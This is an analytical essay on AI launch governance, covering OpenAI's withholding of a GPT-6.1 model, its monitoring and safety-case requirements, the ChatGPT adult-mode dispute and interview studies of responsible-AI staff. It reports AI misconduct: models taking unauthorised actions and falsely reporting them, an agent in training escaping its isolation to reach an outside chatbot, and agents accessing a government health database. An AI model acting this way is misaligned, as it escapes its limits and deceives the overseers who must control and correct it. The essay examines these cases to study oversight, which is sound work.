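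The cancellation embarrassed OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the company kept the underlying base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited only weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model.

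### Stricter requirements

In November OpenAI set out its new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training the model or withhold it.

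Before employees can use a model in their normal work, testers check whether it tries to get around safety restrictions. They also replay records of earlier work in Codex to see how the new model would behave. Other tests measure how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour. For example, a model is easier to monitor when its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat.

Internal use is already risky, because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. It also produces evidence that a short test cannot, because employees give the model real work over a longer period. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use, runs further evaluations and automated attacks, and has outsiders test its most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage.

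An incident on September 20 shows why a company should decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. An agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours. An automatic stop could have saved more than two hours, while faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. OpenAI now stops such work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

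OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the cancellation became public, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. Under such a rule, a developer without enough evidence of safety would have to stop, whereas in April 2025 the uneasy testers had in effect needed to prove that something was wrong.

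### Did measurement make the difference?

OpenAI overruled its testers in 2025, when they had only a hunch, and listened to them in 2026, when they had measurements. The stronger evidence may explain the different outcome, but the two decisions also differed in other ways.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against launching | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | It did worse than its predecessor in two areas |
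| Evidence for launching | Good evaluations and a popular trial version | Better writing and more ability on long tasks |
| Use of deception tests | Mostly to track progress | A stated reason to withhold the model |
| Main worry | Harmful flattery in conversation | Unauthorised actions and false reports of them |
| After a mistake | Restore the old model in about a day | Restore the old model and repair what agents had done |

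The third row is the biggest problem for the simple explanation. OpenAI already had evaluations for deception in April 2025, but it did not usually let them block a launch. If GPT-4o had done badly on one, the company might well have released it anyway. By September 2026, a bad result on deception could help stop a release. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise, but no public evidence shows that the promise led to it.

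Outside pressure had grown as well. California's law on frontier models was in force, and the EU had gained the power to enforce its own rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these laws and included loss of control among the risks. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced disclosure rules, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The company also doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

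*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. Anthropic's leaders had called for companies to slow development, and Sam Altman had supported the idea. OpenAI had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because of the incident with the outside chatbot. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause, when launching a model known for exceeding its instructions would have been unusually awkward.

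GPT-6.1 is better compared with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-4o, because OpenAI released Astra only weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1. Both models could work as agents, and both decisions came after the Hugging Face incident and under the same laws. Jain attributed the different decisions to GPT-6.1's worse performance in testing. The comparison is imperfect because pressure on the company increased during September, but it is fairly good evidence that the test results mattered.

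However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, even though the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI explained this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had more ways to limit misuse than to stop an agent from deceiving its users. It can block requests for hacking help, restrict the strongest abilities to approved users and close attackers' accounts, but these measures do much less to protect an honest customer from a misleading agent. Monitoring could catch some false reports, but a reliable fix probably requires more training, so it made sense to wait for another version. If this is right, the choice between cancelling and restricting a launch after bad results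 depends partly on whether an effective safeguard is available.

Two well-known decisions are also a small and unusual sample. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had delayed model releases. Some of those delays may have begun with a hunch. Outsiders mostly hear about a tester's unease when a company ignores it and the launch then goes wrong, so hunches may have more influence than they appear to.

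Neither case is direct evidence about policy staff, because researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and model designers had the doubts about GPT-4o. Like a product policy team, the designers judged the model against written rules about its behaviour. A policy team with engineers could have built the missing test for flattery in a few days. But if OpenAI had treated that test like the deception tests of the time, it would have added the result to a record of overall progress, and the launch could still have gone ahead.

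### Should a company make these decisions alone?

Jackson thought OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and deserved credit for it, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision had been OpenAI's to make. A company earns more if it has the best model, and competitors may overtake even a careful company if it delays a release. Jackson also had specific reasons to distrust OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

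In response to people who dismiss cancellations like this as publicity, Jackson said that many people who work on AI sincerely fear it, and that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. This seems right, though a company can be sincere about a danger and still benefit from appearing responsible. Jackson's main argument, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, is that if governments cannot assess models and decide whether they are safe enough, the public has to rely on every leading company making the right decision each time.

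There is a good case for leaving much of the judgement inside companies. Their staff can test unfinished versions, read the training records and talk to the engineers who made a change. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the old version of GPT-4o within days of launching the new one. OpenAI can hold back a model because several experienced people dislike how it behaves, whereas a government that blocked a product on that basis would have trouble defending the decision in court.

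An outside regulator might also have missed the flattery. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a law aimed at major new models might not have covered it. A regulator that did review it would have seen good evaluation results and a successful A/B test. Requiring approval for every update would cover updates like this one, but it would also delay fixes, including the return to the old version, unless the law exempted them.

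According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements behind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring require the company to consider only its mission when making safety decisions. The board committee also has power over releases, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has used some of that power. But the committee cannot restrain Google or Meta, and it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is not an outside check in Jackson's sense.

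OpenAI does not defend complete independence either. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported stronger public institutions to test models before release and help with independent assessments. Testing a model still gives a government much less power than a right to stop its release. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for companies. These would reduce the pressure behind the competitor clause in the *Preparedness Framework*, because a company would have less reason to fear that another would launch without safeguards.

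Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further. None had become law by early December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

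Compulsory approval would have mattered most if OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite its test results. A regulator could then have refused, if it had seen the results or had the engineers and compute to repeat the tests. Resident evaluators might have been more useful in April 2025. Before the launch, they could have heard the testers' doubts, asked what "slightly off" meant, and noticed that OpenAI had no test for a fault that its own Model Spec discouraged. But they would depend on the company's staff for much of their information, and over time they might become reluctant to embarrass the people they worked beside. To be useful in a dispute, they would need their own access to models and records, and a way to report to the regulator without asking the company first.

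## OpenAI's product policy team and the dispute over adult content

OpenAI's product policy staff were more directly involved in another launch dispute, over whether ChatGPT should write erotica for adults. Sam Altman promised the feature in October 2025, the head of product policy opposed it, and in March 2026 the company shelved it indefinitely.

### How the team works

The fullest public description of the team comes from an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* in which Kevin Frazier interviewed Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at OpenAI (Frazier and Fuller, 2025). Fuller said the team belongs to the company's strategy organisation. It advises the people who build products and is responsible for the rules on what users may ask ChatGPT to do. It also considers how to enforce those rules, including how strict the automated checks on users' requests should be and when to penalise someone.

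A review starts when a product team has an idea, sketches the features and sends them to product policy, which gathers people from across the company to think of everything that could go wrong. They list the risks in a large matrix and propose a remedy for each. The people building the product have to agree to the remedies, which must also fit the team's vision and the available resources. Staff then test the remedies, and if one fails, they try again.

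The policy team therefore joins much earlier than a reviewer who first sees a product in launch week. But the builders seem to have a near-veto over remedies, since they could reject one that works but makes the product less appealing. Fuller did not mention any right for the policy team to stop a launch.

Fuller, a lawyer by training, doesn't write code, and he did not say who builds or runs the tests. Some of his colleagues may be engineers, but the team he described gets its technical help from elsewhere in the company. He said he had never seen the process fail. He was speaking about three months after OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so he was either judging the process generously or talking only about tests of agreed remedies.

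He did explain that someone who wanted a particular result could design such a test to produce it, without falsifying any data. Fuller had never seen a colleague do this, but a policy team that cannot examine how a test works would have trouble noticing if someone did.

Fuller tells a story about working with engineers at Meta, his previous employer, where he wrote the rules on nudity for a new image generator. Meta's complicated rules for users' photos depended on clothing, pose and camera position. For the generator, Fuller replaced them with a short ban on genitals and women's nipples. Within a week, the model was producing realistic pictures of naked people who lacked those body parts.

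A few hundred trial images would have exposed the problem before anyone trained the model on the rule. To address this, Fuller shared the policymaking with one colleague from Meta's legal team and one from engineering, which he thought produced much better rules than he could have written alone. Working closely with engineers from other teams may therefore be a cheaper substitute for a policy team having its own, at least while those engineers have time and agree about what to test.

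### The announcement

By May 2024, OpenAI was exploring whether it could offer erotica and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write the document that raised the question, said OpenAI was not trying to create AI pornography and ruled out sexual deepfakes.

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December, 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reported. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Some employees were frustrated, particularly because OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing experts only hours earlier. Altman also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue.

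Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch while cinemas take precautions to protect children. He said the company would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

### Beiermeister's objection and dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. She told colleagues she opposed the plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, according to a *Journal* report relayed in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak and the company was not doing enough to keep adult content away from teenagers. Employees had also identified risks to users' wellbeing, according to The Decoder, including compulsive use, a drift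 towards more extreme material, and less time for real relationships.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the opening of the *Journal*'s article, which The Currency republished. Beiermeister said, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI praised her work and denied that her departure was connected to the concerns she had raised, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

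The public evidence does not show which account is right. Responsible-AI staff at other companies have described personal risks in raising concerns, but their experience does not show why OpenAI dismissed the executive.

### The outside advisers

In January OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on the plan. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access to the adult content. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

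The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) gave the members only an advisory role and stated, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the company was entitled to proceed. The council included researchers in psychology, psychiatry and child development, but its opposition rested on predicted effects, because nobody had yet measured how months of erotic conversation with ChatGPT would affect people.

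### How well OpenAI could recognise minors

The measurement most relevant to the launch concerned a system that estimates users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system uses a person's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active, and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for teenagers. Adults restricted by mistake can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside verification company.

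OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate. Engadget reported that the *Journal* found the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, gives an error rate of about 10% from internal testing. That figure may also count adults classed as minors, or it may come from a different version of the system. Neither account names the team that measured the errors, and it is not publicly known whether product policy staff saw the results before Beiermeister left.

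About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, and some accounts describe all of them as under 18. If they were, an error rate of 12% would class 12 million minors as adults, and a rate of 10% would class 10 million. Both totals are too high if the figure includes 18- and 19-year-olds. Not all of these minors would look for erotica, but if one in ten did, 1.2 million would get access at the 12% rate.

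OpenAI could reduce this number by classifying more borderline users as minors, but it would then restrict more adults. The table compares two settings, assuming 100 million minors and 900 million adults. Only the 12% and the number of minors come from the reporting, and the other figures are invented.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors classed as adults | 12%, or 12 million | 4%, or 4 million |
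| Adults classed as minors | 5%, or 45 million | 15%, or 135 million |

The stricter setting protects 8 million more minors and inconveniences 90 million more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were already annoyed that the system had restricted them by mistake, and worried that proving their age could compromise their privacy.

The same results also show that, at the looser setting, 98.6% of the accounts classed as adult belong to adults. A product manager could truthfully start a launch summary with that more favorable figure, while a policy team would probably start with the 12 million minors.

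Complaints can show when the system mistakes adults for minors, but a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult has little reason to complain. To measure how often it misclassifies minors, OpenAI needs accounts that it knows belong to them, such as those linked to a parent's account. With 1,000 of these accounts, a measured error rate of 12% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%. The true rate could be higher, because teenagers with linked accounts may behave differently from those who lie about their age. This test would need very little compute, but a policy team could not run it without access to account data.

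### The delays

OpenAI first moved the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported that the company postponed the feature again in early March. The company said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Futurism quoted its statement to the *Journal* that "getting the experience right will take more time" and reported that a launch was still expected in about a month.

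Instead, on March 26, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* adds that OpenAI lacked hard data on these effects.

The Next Web describes several other problems. Engineers had to get explicit writing from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. Some employees thought the project did not fit OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The company was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

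Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggested that this may have been the decisive objection, and it could be right. At OpenAI, the safety evidence and the financial argument both favoured waiting, whereas Facebook's engineers had to argue against their company's main source of revenue.

In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult content feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotica. OpenAI does not seem to have launched the feature since. But it has introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for younger users, according to CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026), and age prediction now helps decide who gets that version. OpenAI acknowledges in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that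 the predictions are "not perfect".

Even if OpenAI estimated every user's age correctly, teenagers would be only as safe as the version of ChatGPT they were sent to. In October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the new version extensively and found failures in five areas.

### What the policy team's own tests could have changed

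Tests by the policy team would have had the best chance of changing the timing. If the team had measured the age system's errors before October 2025, it could have proposed a condition for the launch, such as a maximum share of known minors misclassified as adults. OpenAI could then have announced that condition instead of a launch month. But Altman surprised his own staff with the announcement, and test results would not have influenced him if he had not asked for them.

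The policy team could also have tested stronger safeguards. OpenAI already planned to allow only written erotica at launch, but it could also have required everyone who wanted access to prove their age with a selfie or government ID. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests such a check, although The Next Web reports that the plan relied on age prediction instead. If 1.2 million minors misclassified as adults tried to get in and the check stopped 95% of them, 60,000 would still succeed. The team could have measured how many teenagers passed the check and how many adults gave up on it.

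The filter for illegal scenarios would be harder to approve. If testers collected 30,000 answers without finding a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. If 10 million erotic conversations a week each included one such answer, there could be up to 1,000 failures a week. A policy team might reasonably refuse to accept that rate for sexual material about children, whatever rate it accepted for ordinary rule-breaking.

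Emotional dependence would take months to study. OpenAI could have given a random half of a group of adult volunteers access to erotica, then compared how the two halves used ChatGPT and how their relationships with other people fared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dependence from 5% to 7% of users, it would have needed about 2,200 people in each half. A six-month trial starting with Altman's announcement would have ended in April 2026, just after the company shelved the plan for lack of such evidence. But a trial of that size could not have shown whether erotica made suicide more likely, because suicide is too rare.

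The team's own tests would have been less likely to change the decision itself. OpenAI had internal evidence of the age system's errors, and its advisers unanimously opposed the plan, yet it was still preparing to launch in March. A second measurement of the same problem might have added little. The product policy team would have gained more from a rule that the feature could not launch until the error rate fell below an agreed limit, provided executives could not quietly change that limit.

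### What no test could settle

Someone would still have to choose that limit. At an error rate of 1%, the system would classify a million minors as adults. Altman's comparison with films supports tolerating some mistakes, since teenagers sometimes get into R-rated films too. But a mistake may matter more with a chatbot because, unlike a film, it responds to the user and can remember earlier conversations.

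The dispute is also about whether a company should decide what legal material adults may read. Fuller told Frazier that, in his personal view, adults should be able to see and interact with nudity, and that companies perhaps should not censor legal content that people like and that does not hurt them. Someone could agree with Fuller about all of this, and about every error rate, and still think that OpenAI should leave erotica to other companies.

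Age checks also create a conflict between safety and privacy, because the most reliable ones require adults to show their face or an identity document to a company they may not trust. Fuller argued that a team needs people who care most about safety and people who care most about privacy, or it will go too far in one direction. Engineers can tell such a team how many minors each check would stop and how many adults would refuse it, but the members would still have to argue about how much privacy to give up.

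## What interviews with responsible-AI staff show

The public heard about the disputes at OpenAI, Google and Facebook because somebody leaked a document, talked to a reporter or lost a job. Most launches get no such publicity, so these cases may not be typical. Staff elsewhere might win or lose most of their arguments without outsiders noticing.

Several groups of researchers have interviewed people whose job is to find and reduce harm from their company's AI, work that companies usually call "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". The staff's accounts mostly resemble what happened at Facebook. Staff could often show that something was wrong but had trouble getting anyone to change it.

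### Who took part

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of another job.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

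The most useful study for questions about releases is by Ahlawat and colleagues, who asked what happened to a product after ethics staff found a problem with it. They interviewed 26 people who worked in the United States for eight technology companies, three of them social media companies. They held the interviews between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to release chatbots.

All three groups found people through LinkedIn, personal contacts or referrals, so none has a random sample. Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk. But many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so people with the worst stories may also be missing.

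Interviews also record what people believe happened. An ethics specialist knows that a product launched without the recommended fix, but may not know why. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted they knew little about how product teams made final decisions.

The people interviewed are also an imperfect match for policy teams. Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy staff. Rakova and colleagues interviewed four people in policy jobs and three in legal ones, but pooled their answers with those of engineers, product managers and others.

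In a more recent review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) read 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that companies had created more specialised jobs, formal reviews and routine fairness tests since 2023, but more than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the researchers probably interviewed people at the same few large companies.

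### Finding problems and fixing them

The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. This is because measuring a problem takes little away from the product team, while fixing it may require the team to drop a feature, give up some engineers' time or delay its launch.

One team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing system, where engineers could compare it with business results each time they tried a change. This is close to the standing test recommended in the argument for technical capacity. But a member of the team said including the metric "is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Facebook's engagement test, by contrast, came with a rule about what to do after a bad result.

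Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether such a metric has any effect. A company can count how often an update exceeds the metric's limit and gets approved anyway. Suppose it tests 400 updates in a year, with these invented results:

| | Launched | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Over the fairness limit | 36 | 4 |
| Within the limit | 324 | 36 |

The company held back 10% of updates whether they passed or failed the test, so the metric probably made no difference to its decisions, even though the ethics team could point to four unfair updates among those held back. Engineers who can see the metric may improve a model before its final test, and the table would not show that success.

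Setting the limit is also difficult. Ali and colleagues report that when ethics staff recommended fairness tools to engineers, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could say, because neither the law nor the company had settled what counted as fair. The question matters because, without a limit, the people in a launch meeting have no agreed way to use the score.

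Some companies also demanded evidence that staff could hardly ever produce. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement (the names in this study are pseudonyms), helped study whether the company should prevent harm by making parts of its product slower or less convenient to use. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by changing it. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. When the evidence was uncertain, the company's standard favoured leaving the product alone, unlike Anthropic's approach to Claude Opus 4.

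Not everyone in these jobs wanted more authority. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their main contribution was good analysis and that they lacked the background to make the final trade-offs. One applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. Jen Gennai took a similar view of her reviewers' role at Google.

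### Engineers and access

The same applied scientist joined the work on a major launch and was told, in effect, "You have 3 months before we ship". The scientist was also told to do what was possible, but that the findings would not matter. The company already had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

Product teams also refused to give this scientist's group an interface that behaved like the finished product. With such an interface, a tester can write a program that sends thousands of prompts and saves the answers. The group instead had to write its own scripts to collect the product's outputs. Reviewers without programming skills could not have done this, so the case supports giving reviewers engineers. It supports giving them access even more strongly, because the group would not have needed a workaround if the product teams had cooperated.

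A dispute over a generative AI product ended in a compromise. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team saw the ability to handle them as an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This account comes from the same applied scientist as those about the deadline and the scripts, so the three reflect one person's experience rather than independent cases.

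Conflicts over deadlines were worse when ethics teams had no engineers to offer. Product teams usually planned two weeks to three months ahead and often thought about responsible AI only at the end. By then there was no time for a thorough fix such as collecting new data, so one engineer focused on fixes that a product team could still apply.

An ethics team with its own engineers can get a fix made with much less of the product team's time. Suppose a fix would take one engineer six weeks, and the product team has five engineers and 12 weeks until launch. Making the fix itself would take a tenth of the product team's remaining engineering time. If the ethics team's engineers did the work and one product engineer spent half a week checking their code, it would use less than 1% of that time. The product manager might still object to the fix, but could no longer say that nobody was available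 to make it.

Hurried fixes can also cause new problems. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company added a list of blocked words that broke other systems. An ethics team with engineers could have tested the list first.

Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that ethics teams have dedicated engineers, partly so that the teams can control their own timetables. This is a sensible inference from the interviews, but the researchers did not test it. Deng and colleagues found that companies often reserve their engineers for building models, which leaves too few for fairness testing and similar work.

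One person, however, described a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no responsibility for any product, so it had to go around the company looking for product teams that would work with it. Half of the people in this study were engineers or researchers. Many of them had the skills to run a test but still described a lack of authority.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

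Another tester's team broke into an AI system for weather prediction and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which lay in the system's basic design, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop. The evidence was strong, but it was unwelcome because acting on it would have been so expensive. The study is weak evidence of how common such orders are, because its sample was only 17 people, of whom five were university researchers and more than half had less than a year's experience.

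Staff without formal power have sometimes gained influence by measuring models. Rakova and colleagues heard of several cases in which volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for launch, and their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team. The volunteers had to do this work in their own time, and some risked their careers. Still, their experience is the best evidence in these studies that having the measurements gives people influence.

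### Deadlines, reorganisations and personal risk

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely met open hostility. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that product teams liked her suggestions but had to meet their launch dates. Leaders had set those dates to beat investors' expectations. According to Morgan, a former engineer, no vice president wanted to defend an ethics team that was getting in the way of someone's launch.

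A director called Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, that launches already had their own reviews and metrics, and that problems rarely surfaced. His confidence seems misplaced, because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. But he was right that a small team cannot examine everything by hand, which is a good reason to build tests that many product teams can run themselves.

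These companies measured success by a few central metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Managers set quarterly goals and judged people by them, so an engineer who spent a month on fairness might have little to show at the next performance review. Rakova and colleagues had found much the same in 2019. Staff tried to measure their work in clicks or new users, but these metrics suited it badly, and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none.

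Frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder because staff depended heavily on knowing the right people, and a reorganisation could quickly undo a year of introductions. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. A team with its own tests would probably lose less, since it would still have its code and past results after its managers changed.

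Some product managers may not know whom to ask for help. Ali and colleagues contacted ten at large companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people from the researchers' own networks prove very little, but *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), based on interviews and a survey, also found widespread uncertainty among product managers about what responsible use of generative AI meant, partly because companies gave unclear guidance.

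Objecting also carried a personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to stop a launch, or blow the whistle afterwards, and he had no protection if he did. People from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly. Ayesha, a woman of colour, felt that she had to speak up when she saw something terrible, and stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Several people mentioned the widely reported departure of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, from Google as a warning.

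A compulsory test would take some of this burden off individuals, because the result would reach the launch meeting even if nobody there wanted to raise the subject.

### What did change products

Legal requirements worked best for getting companies to act. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer's statement that a regulation required something would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A legal duty attaches definite consequences to a vague harm, and companies set up well-funded teams to document their models or reduce discrimination in advertising. Deng and colleagues found that even an upcoming law could help staff get funding and support.

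But legal requirements also determined what staff worked on. One team studied how to explain algorithms to users until the company moved it to compliance. A member thought the team was now doing what was right for the business, not for the people who would use the products. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee much effort. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant, since regulators would pursue the least compliant one.

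Many staff presented an ethical problem as a fault in the product. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them build something better. This was often an honest description of the problem. For example, a social media platform that pays some creators less because of their race is unfair and will also lose those creators' trust.

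The approach works less well when a harm affects few people or when fixing it makes the product less profitable. An engineer working on information integrity wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team saw that these posts were too small a share of the total to affect its main goals. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix done if it would clearly hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk. The eating-disorder test in the worked example could face the same problem, because the users it protects are a small minority.

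Staff briefly had much more power during a crisis. Rakova and colleagues found in 2019 that disastrous press coverage was the most common reason for companies to act, and staff learned to ask what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In 2023, interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams accepted stronger measures around elections and public unrest. One engineer had built a tool to sort sensitive content during such periods, and it led to a broader project.

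A company that relies on crises to prompt fixes will fix problems late, and mainly the ones that reporters notice. Staff at some companies knew before launch about faults in generative AI products that later made the news. A crisis also forces people to build tools quickly for one product, and these tools may be no use for the next one.

Backing from executives gave responsible-AI teams staff, money for new data sets, and help in arguments with product teams, but relying on it made their work fragile. One engineer feared that executives could wipe out a team's work "overnight" by changing their minds, and companies laid off several of the study's participants before or after their interviews. When money was short, responsible-AI teams took on less ambitious work and some product teams stopped cooperating.

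Compulsory release reviews gave staff a more regular source of influence. At first, staff had to persuade product teams to take part in optional reviews, but some companies later made the reviews a condition of release. Senior leaders read the review documents closely and asked whether product teams had picked only their best results. Reviewers could require essential changes before a launch and leave other fixes for a later version. Postponing those fixes is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a launch, but product teams have less reason to hurry afterward.

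Products that legal and policy staff had marked as high-risk got especially close attention in these reviews. Policy staff can therefore influence a release before any testing begins, by deciding which products need thorough tests. But a product they judge harmless may get little scrutiny, and they may misjudge it if they have no evidence of their own. In the earlier study by Ali and colleagues, only a small minority of interviewees described compulsory assessments of this kind.

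### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

These interviews support the argument's claims about engineers and access. Staff who lacked them tested late, worked around obstacles and proposed fixes that someone else had to build. The interviews also suggest that measuring a problem does not by itself give a team influence. The same measurement could lead to a change or to nothing, depending on whether it had the backing of a law, a review or a senior executive.

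No one yet knows how much difference it makes for a policy team to have its own engineers. None of these interview studies compares similar teams with and without engineers, and Deng and colleagues describe no such comparison in their review. Of the 161 studies they read, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They also noted a lack of research on policy staff and on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the groups most relevant to this question.

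Comparing existing teams could mislead, because a company that gives its ethics team ten engineers probably takes the team more seriously in other ways too. The team might have more influence even if the engineers contributed nothing. A large company could run a better test by randomly choosing which products' reviewers get engineers, then counting how many launches in each group changed after a reviewer raised a concern.

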